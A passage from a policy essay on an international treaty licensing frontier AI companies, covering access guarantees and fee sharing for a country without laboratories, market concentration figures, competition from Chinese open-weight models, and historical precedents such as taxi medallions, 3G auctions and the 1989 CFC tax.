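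Marland would get a share of the models, profits and votes in such a laboratory, though probably a small one. A poorer country with nothing to contribute might not be invited. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubts that Europe should join the race at all. She suggests building smaller, more efficient models, and questions whether a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of closing it. Building such models is probably the better use of public money for a country of Marland's size.

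### Guaranteed access and shared fees

A treaty could address the complaint about access by binding the home states of licensed companies. The simplest rule would be equal treatment, so a government could suspend a model for foreign users on safety grounds only if it also suspended it for its own citizens. This rule would have allowed the worldwide shutdown of 12 June, but it would have stopped the United States from restoring Mythos to American organisations first, unless the foreign partners posed some particular risk.

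No major power would sign such a treaty without an exception for national security, and the June order shows how broadly a government can interpret one. The treaty could narrow the exception by requiring the government to name the users it distrusts and show its evidence to a few officials of the licensing body. An ally could then challenge a ban on all foreigners. A court would probably rule too late to help in an 18-day shutdown, but governments that expect to justify their orders may draft them more carefully.

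Marland's hospitals would also gain little from a guarantee that they may buy a model if they cannot afford it. The French AI and Digital Council notes that AI companies have heavily subsidised access to their best models, which is likely to change as Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public.

Marland already has one form of insurance, because it can download an open-weight model that no foreign government can switch off. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models are between three and more than six months behind the best closed ones, and expect security agencies to resist the release of open models as they become more dangerous. A licensing treaty would probably restrict open models too, which would take away Marland's insurance. This is the strongest argument for guaranteeing access in the treaty itself.

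Sharing fees would at least partly answer the complaint about profits. Suppose the treaty charged licensed companies 1% of their revenue and divided the money by population among the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China. On annual revenue of $100 billion, the charge would raise $1 billion, or about 15 cents a person, and Marland would receive $1.5 million. A 10% charge would bring Marland $15 million, enough to pay for a competent regulator but less than a four-hundredth of the cost of the leading training run of 2028. Companies would also pass some of the charge on to their customers, including those in Marland. How much the companies could afford to pay depends on how far licences protect them from competition.

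None of these remedies gives Marland a vote on the safety standard. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, but neither can approve or refuse a laboratory's work. The licensing body's council could include states without laboratories, although the home states of the leading companies would probably insist on a veto.

| Complaint | Ranking states | Company licences | Company licences with remedies |
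|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Lower class, perhaps permanently | Same rights as any other state | Same rights as any other state |
| Ability to build | Illegal and unaffordable | Legal but unaffordable | A small share in a joint laboratory |
| Access to the products | Whatever the upper class promised | At the discretion of companies and their home states | Equal treatment, apart from security exceptions |
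| Share of the profits | None, unless the treaty grants one | None, unless the treaty grants one | Modest fees |
| A vote on the rules | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the council | A say in the joint laboratory, and perhaps a council seat |

Some of the remedies, such as guaranteed access and shared fees, could also be included in a treaty that ranked states, and Marland might find it easier to ask for them there. A state that accepts a lower rank visibly gives something up and can demand compensation, as the non-nuclear states did in obtaining the NPT's promises on peaceful nuclear technology. Under company licences, the United States and China could reply that Marland has given up nothing, since its companies are free to apply. Marland could therefore have equal status but less access than a lower-ranked state that had bargained well.

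Marland's signature would still be valuable under either design, because a laboratory could escape the rules by moving to any country that had not signed. The best time for Marland to demand guaranteed access and a share of the fees is therefore before it ratifies.

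## Would company licences create an oligopoly?

A fee on licensed companies can raise a lot of money only if the licences make those companies unusually profitable. Critics of licensing think they would, by turning frontier AI into an oligopoly, a market in which a few firms control most of the supply and can influence prices and terms.

The worry that licences would create an oligopoly combines three claims. Licences may keep rivals out, because a company without one cannot legally compete. Licence holders may then earn a licence rent, the extra profit a firm makes because others are not permitted to compete with it. They may also capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. Any one of these can be true without the others. Ten licensed companies could compete on price until none earned a rent, and a regulator that licensed every applicant could still let the industry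 write a weak standard.

### The critics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that a few large companies already stood to gain most from generative AI, and that limiting who may build it would concentrate the industry further. Besides higher prices, they worried about many companies relying on the same model. If thousands of apps run on one model, a security flaw in it exposes all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, one person can be rejected everywhere for the same bad reason. They saw the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture in itself, and expected licensed companies to dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

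Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, reached a similar view from experience. The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the American airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he calls a licence "an act of exclusion". Broadcasters' licences originally came with expectations about fairness and diversity of voices. The industry got those expectations weakened or removed but kept its exclusive rights. Wheeler would give AI a dedicated regulator and a set of standards, as Altman had proposed, but would apply the standards to every provider instead of requiring a licence.

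In his account, rents led to capture because holders of exclusive rights spent their profits on political influence that protected those rights. But this is one former regulator's testimony, and the airwaves are a special case because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so one has to be excluded. No comparable constraint requires a treaty to limit the number of AI laboratories.

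Narayanan and Kapoor also think licensing is unenforceable, because the cost of training keeps falling. This is in tension with their fear of concentration, since a licence that anyone can evade does not protect its holder from much competition. Both objections could still hold for different companies. Careful start-ups might obey the law and stay out of the market while reckless ones carried on without a licence, which would harm safety even more than competition.

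### How concentrated the market is already

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Five score 2,000, three score 3,333 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one firm at 60% and four at 10% each scores 4,000, twice the score for five equal firms.

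Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023. Six equal firms score 1,667 and five score 2,000, so a treaty that issued five licences or fewer would guarantee a highly concentrated market in frontier AI, however evenly the holders shared it.

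The market's current concentration score depends on what one counts. Akimitsu uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers, and gets 1,149 for July 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gets 2,086 for early 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier. Du calls this moderate concentration, which is true only under the old threshold.

Concentration scores are higher when based on spending. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic took 40% of business spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, using figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports a survey of 100 executives by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The executives expected OpenAI to take 53% in 2026 and the other two 18% each. Each investor's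 figures put the company it backs first, which is a reason to distrust the ranking, but both sets give a score well above 1,800. Among consumers, AIMultiple's *LLM market share* gives OpenAI 55% of visits to chatbot websites in August 2026, which alone adds 3,025 points to the score.

| What is counted | Largest shares | Index | Shares from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% for the largest provider | 1,149 | Akimitsu |
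| Use of language models, early 2026 | 81% for the top four firms | 2,086 | Du |
| Business spending, 2025 | 40%, 27%, 21% | At least 2,770 | *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* |
| Large companies' expected spending, 2026 | 53%, 18%, 18% | At least 3,457 | The Decoder |
| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2026 | 55% for OpenAI | At least 3,025 | AIMultiple |

OpenRouter gives the lowest score partly because, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out, its customers are mostly app developers who want to be able to switch models. Its data exclude large negotiated contracts and the AI companies' own consumer products. So the market is probably competitive for customers who can switch easily and highly concentrated for most others.

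A high score does not prove that firms are overcharging, because a company can win a large share by being better. Shares in this market also change quickly. Anthropic had only 12% of business spending in 2023, but by the end of July 2026 it was reportedly earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). OpenAI's rate was $50 billion a year (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). A treaty that allocated licences by market share in 2023 would have favoured OpenAI over Anthropic, which has since overtaken it.

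### High costs came before any licence

Supporters of licensing can reply that the price of chips has already created the oligopoly that critics fear licences would create. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and attributes this to the cost of entry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a RAND study which found that the market has some features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several.

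The markets that supply AI developers are even more concentrated. Akimitsu's index is 1,410 for cloud computing, 4,174 for the fast memory that AI chips need, and 8,100 for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a working chip. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Licensing AI developers would not change the concentration among their suppliers.

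The cost of meeting a safety standard also looks small compared with the cost of computing, at least for the leading developers. If it came to $100 million a year, it would be about 0.25% of Anthropic's current annualised spending on computing, but 10% of a $1 billion annual budget at a smaller developer. The licence would not be what kept the smaller developer from matching Anthropic's largest training runs, but it could well make a company with a cheaper method give up.

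This reply answers the claim that licences would create an oligopoly, but it is less convincing against the claim that they would preserve one. According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, despite the expense. Cheaper training can remove a cost barrier, but a legal barrier remains until it is repealed.

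### Cheap Chinese models

Most of the pressure on the leaders' prices now comes from open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of the platform's tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) at the start of December 2025 and 78% by late November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money, so their customers paid roughly ten times as much per token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence.

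The difference in quality between Chinese and leading American models can be small. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that China's Moonshot AI released a model in July that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. A joint investigation led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were using Chinese models. It found that American businesses choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American systems.

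Competition of this kind can quickly remove excess profits. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered a rival for $0.55. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost. That doesn't quite follow, because DeepSeek might have been selling at a loss. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state funds and subsidised computing. Either way, American developers would face pressure to lower their prices.

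The pressure is weaker for difficult work. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's data, found that even drastic differences in cost did not fully shift demand, and that closed developers kept their pricing power for critical tasks. Businesses also tend to stay with their existing providers. Only 11% of the corporate teams described in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used.

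The models that hold prices down are also the hardest for a treaty to license. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu AI could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Wheeler compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio, and recalls one station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Unlicensed AI is harder to trace, however, because a model running on someone's own computer doesn't send out a signal that regulators can follow, as a pirate station does.

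A licensing treaty that restricted the release of weights would remove the leading companies' cheapest competitors if China joined. Without China, it would preserve that competition but leave dangerous models available. Negotiators could reduce this trade-off by letting developers publish models that pass a safety test, which would keep prices down for routine work. Older models that people have already downloaded would also help keep prices down for a while.

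Cheap Chinese models may become unavailable even without a treaty. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some Chinese developers now require certain large business users to agree to separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered withholding China's most advanced models from foreign users. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* also reports signs that the government will treat some open models differently from others. Chinese policy alone could therefore increase the market power of American companies.

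### An open standard or a fixed number of licences

Whether company licences would create an oligopoly depends largely on whether a treaty limits their number. An open standard gives a licence to every company that meets the requirements, while a cap means that qualified companies can be refused once the licences run out. Most published licensing proposals describe something like an open standard. Hausenloy and colleagues' plan for MAGIC is the clearest exception, since it amounts to a cap of one licence.

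For decades, New York City capped the number of taxi medallions, the permits that allow a cab to pick up passengers on the street. By 2014 there were about 13,500, and some had sold for more than $1 million. Buyers paid that for the right to work in a protected market, so the price directly measured the rent, or extra profit, that the cap created. Then Uber and similar companies put tens of thousands of drivers on the road without medallions, and within a few years the price had fallen below $200,000. A cap on AI licences would be vulnerable to competition from open-weight models in the same way.

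An open standard should produce much smaller rents, because high profits would attract new applicants. But it can still favour large firms. Some of the best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018 and sets rules for handling personal data without limiting how many companies may do so.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching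 most closely.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones.

Both studies compare the market before and after the rules changed, so other events in 2018 could explain part of the difference. Websites and apps are also far cheaper to create than frontier models, so the percentages would not carry over, though the behaviour might. A hospital choosing between two licensed AI companies may pick the more famous one because it seems less likely to lose its licence, so a small laboratory could lose customers even though it had met the standard.

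A treaty can also create a cap by accident, if the standard is so expensive, vague or slow to administer that hardly any companies get a licence. Negotiators could guard against this by publishing the tests, setting a deadline for decisions and charging small applicants less.

### Capture without a cap

Companies can capture even an open standard by influencing how it is written. The leading laboratories know the most about frontier AI and employ most of the people who could inspect it, and they will suggest the procedures they already follow. A rule requiring a large internal security department, for example, might add nothing to Anthropic's costs but exclude a careful company of fifty people that keeps its models on someone else's secure servers. The White House's unpublished review framework shows how easily outsiders can be left out.

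It is less clear that the leading companies want licences for the extra profits that limited competition would bring. OpenAI asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but its domestic plan of 2026 would not let the government's evaluator block a model. A company that expected licences to protect its profits would be unlikely to give up the power that keeps rivals out. OpenAI may have decided that the government could use this power against OpenAI's own models, as the American government had just used its powers against Anthropic's.

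Under an international treaty, governments would also lobby the regulator on behalf of their companies. An official who refused a licence to an American laboratory could expect pressure from the US government. The licensing body could partly protect itself by setting members' contributions by a fixed formula instead of relying on voluntary ones, and by barring inspectors from moving straight into jobs at laboratories they had inspected. It could also publish its reasons whenever it approved a laboratory that its own experts had wanted to refuse.

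### Would fewer laboratories be safer?

A serious argument for capping the number of licences is that every additional laboratory is another place where something can go wrong. Suppose each licence holder has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 5.9% with three holders (1 − 0.98³) and 26% with fifteen.

To bring the risk from fifteen holders down to 5.9%, each would have to reduce its own chance from 2% to about 0.4%. An open standard would therefore have to make each laboratory about five times safer to match a cap of three.

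The calculation assumes that accidents at different laboratories are independent, which is unlikely. Laboratories use the same chips and similar training methods, and inspectors trained together may overlook the same flaw. If one shared weakness caused every disaster, the chance of a disaster would be 2% whether there were three licence holders or fifteen. Real laboratories probably fall between these extremes, in which case the calculation overstates the value of a cap.

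The calculation also assumes that the number of licence holders does not affect how careful each one is. More competitors may mean more pressure to release a model before it is ready, in which case a cap would reduce the risk more than calculated. But three protected companies might become complacent, and a government would find it very hard to shut one down if hospitals and banks relied on it. If each of the three had a 9.6% chance of a disaster, the total risk would be the same as with fifteen companies at 2% each. Independent laboratories can also find faults in one another's models, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor want a wide range of groups to build and evaluate AI.

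The result also depends on the period that the 2% covers. If it is the risk over ten years, a cap of three holders might look acceptable. If it is the risk each year, three holders would have a 45% chance of at least one disaster within a decade, and fifteen would have a 95% chance. In that case, no laboratory should be doing the work, so there would be no reason to argue about how many to license. No version of the calculation includes laboratories that operate without a licence.

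Nobody knows the true probabilities, so negotiators cannot use these figures to decide how many licences to issue. But the figures show that capping the number of licences is a poor substitute for a demanding standard, and that licensing every company that meets a weak standard could be more dangerous than an oligopoly.

### Sharing out a limited number

If a treaty did cap the number of licences, it would need a way to choose among qualified companies. The simplest is to give the licences to the incumbents. This would avoid disruption, and the current leaders might support a treaty that protected their position. But it would also reward the companies that had grown fastest before there were rules, and companies might race to qualify during negotiations. A cut-off date set in the past, like the NPT's, might prevent the race, but it would also permanently exclude newcomers.

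An auction charges companies for the rent in advance. In 2000 the British government auctioned five licences for third-generation mobile networks. Four companies already ran networks in Britain, so the government reserved the largest licence for a newcomer. The auction raised £22.5 billion, including £4.4 billion from the newcomer, which built what is now the Three network.

If AI licences were allocated by auction alone, the highest bidder might be the company that expected to save most on safety. The licensing body would have to hold the safety test first and let only companies that passed bid. Bids would also be lower than in the telephone auction, because a frontier licence would have to be easy to withdraw.

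Sweden awarded four third-generation mobile licences on merit in the same year, judging applicants' plans largely on promised coverage. Telia, the country's largest operator, did not get one, so a contest on merit need not favour the incumbent. But the winners had promised to cover practically the whole population by the end of 2003, and they missed the deadline. If officials gave AI laboratories points for safety plans, laboratories could also win licences with promises they then failed to keep. Officials could reasonably give points for test results and past incidents, although a new company would have few of either.

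The least bad arrangement for a capped system is probably a pass-or-fail safety test followed by an auction of short-term licences, with at least one reserved for a newcomer. This would still be worse for competition than having no cap.

### The ozone allowances and the 1989 tax

The United States has already tried giving valuable permits to incumbents. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, it had to limit the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Environmental Protection Agency gave existing producers and importers free allowances in proportion to the amounts they had handled in 1986. Only five companies made CFCs in the country.

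The limit helped both the ozone layer and those companies. When the supply of a useful chemical shrinks, its price rises, and allowance holders keep the difference between that price and their costs. The government had restricted output for the producers, so they did not need to collude. The EPA estimated that the windfall would total $1.8 billion to $7.2 billion by the end of the century. It considered an auction or a fee, but doubted that it had the legal power to impose either.

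Congress did have that power, and in 1989 it passed a tax on the chemicals, partly to recover the windfall and partly to reduce the budget deficit. From 1990 the tax was $1.37 per pound, multiplied by a factor for the damage each chemical does. The two most common CFCs had a factor of 1 and CFC-113 had a factor of 0.8, so its tax was about $1.10 a pound.

Suppose a chemical costs 60 cents a pound to make and the limit on supply pushes the price to $2. A producer with a free allowance earns a rent of $1.40 a pound, and a tax of $1.37 recovers all but 3 cents of it. Buyers still pay $2 because the limit sets the price, so the tax falls on the producer. Congress later raised the rate sharply, and American production fell below the permitted amount. By then the tax was probably restricting output more than the allowances were, and an allowance was no longer worth much.

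An AI treaty could combine a cap with a tax in this way, but the tax would be harder to set. Officials can weigh a chemical, but they cannot easily tell how much of Anthropic's profit comes from holding a licence and how much comes from having a better model. Revenue from the ozone tax went to the US Treasury. A separate fund, set up in 1990 and paid for by richer governments, helped developing countries with the costs of giving up CFCs.

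### Access duties and competition law

Taxing a rent does not help the customers who pay the higher price. A treaty could instead require licence holders to supply other businesses on fair terms. This would matter most where a developer competes with its own customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* gives the example of Cursor, which was built largely on Anthropic's models and now competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot together have over 70% of the market for AI coding tools. Anthropic could weaken Cursor by charging it more or by holding back the newest model. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that control of this infrastructure will decide whether entrepreneurs or oligopolists build future applications.

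*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical study, compares possible remedies and recommends a duty not to discriminate between customers, which auditors could check. It would break up companies only as a last resort, and it advises against basing prices on cost because that would weaken the incentive to innovate. Forcing companies to open up their models completely could also backfire. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a dominant firm under such an order may stop trying to keep its customers in the long run and raise its fees immediately.

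A duty to supply would sometimes conflict with safety. No treaty should force Anthropic to sell Mythos to everyone, for example. But a company that may refuse customers on safety grounds can also use safety as a pretext for refusing a competitor. The licensing body would have to review refusals, so it would be judging business disputes as well as AI models.

Competition authorities can block mergers between licence holders and punish them for fixing prices, but they cannot normally order another regulator to issue more licences. Cases are also slow, usually taking five to ten years according to *The Inference Bottleneck*. Competition law can also hinder safety work, because rivals that fear prosecution may avoid working together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes Anthropic's view that clearer rules would help settle how laboratories can cooperate on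 safety standards. A treaty could list the safety information that licence holders may exchange and forbid them to discuss prices.

### Rents have to exist before anyone can share them

Governments that want a share of AI profits have an awkward incentive to let those profits be large. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that a 1% rise in the price of AI reduces its use by slightly more than 1%. Suppose the licensed companies have revenue of $100 billion a year and running costs of $60 billion, and that protection from competition lets them raise prices by 10%. If use falls by 10%, revenue falls to $99 billion and running costs to $54 billion. The companies' margin grows from $40 billion to $45 billion, and the extra $5 billion is the licence rent.

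A charge of 1% of revenue would take about a fifth of that rent. A 10% charge would be nearly twice the rent, and the companies would have to cut investment or raise prices again. If competition had prevented the first price rise, there would be no rent, and any charge would just be a tax on AI.

Customers pay the rent, including customers in the countries that the rent is supposed to help. You and Bye put the market for generative AI at around a thousandth of the world economy. If Marland, the imagined country without a laboratory, spent at the same rate, it would pay about $300 million a year for AI. If half of that went to licensed companies, a 10% price rise would cost Marland up to $15 million a year, ten times the $1.5 million it would receive from a 1% charge. With a 10% charge, Marland would roughly break even, provided that the companies did not pass the charge on.
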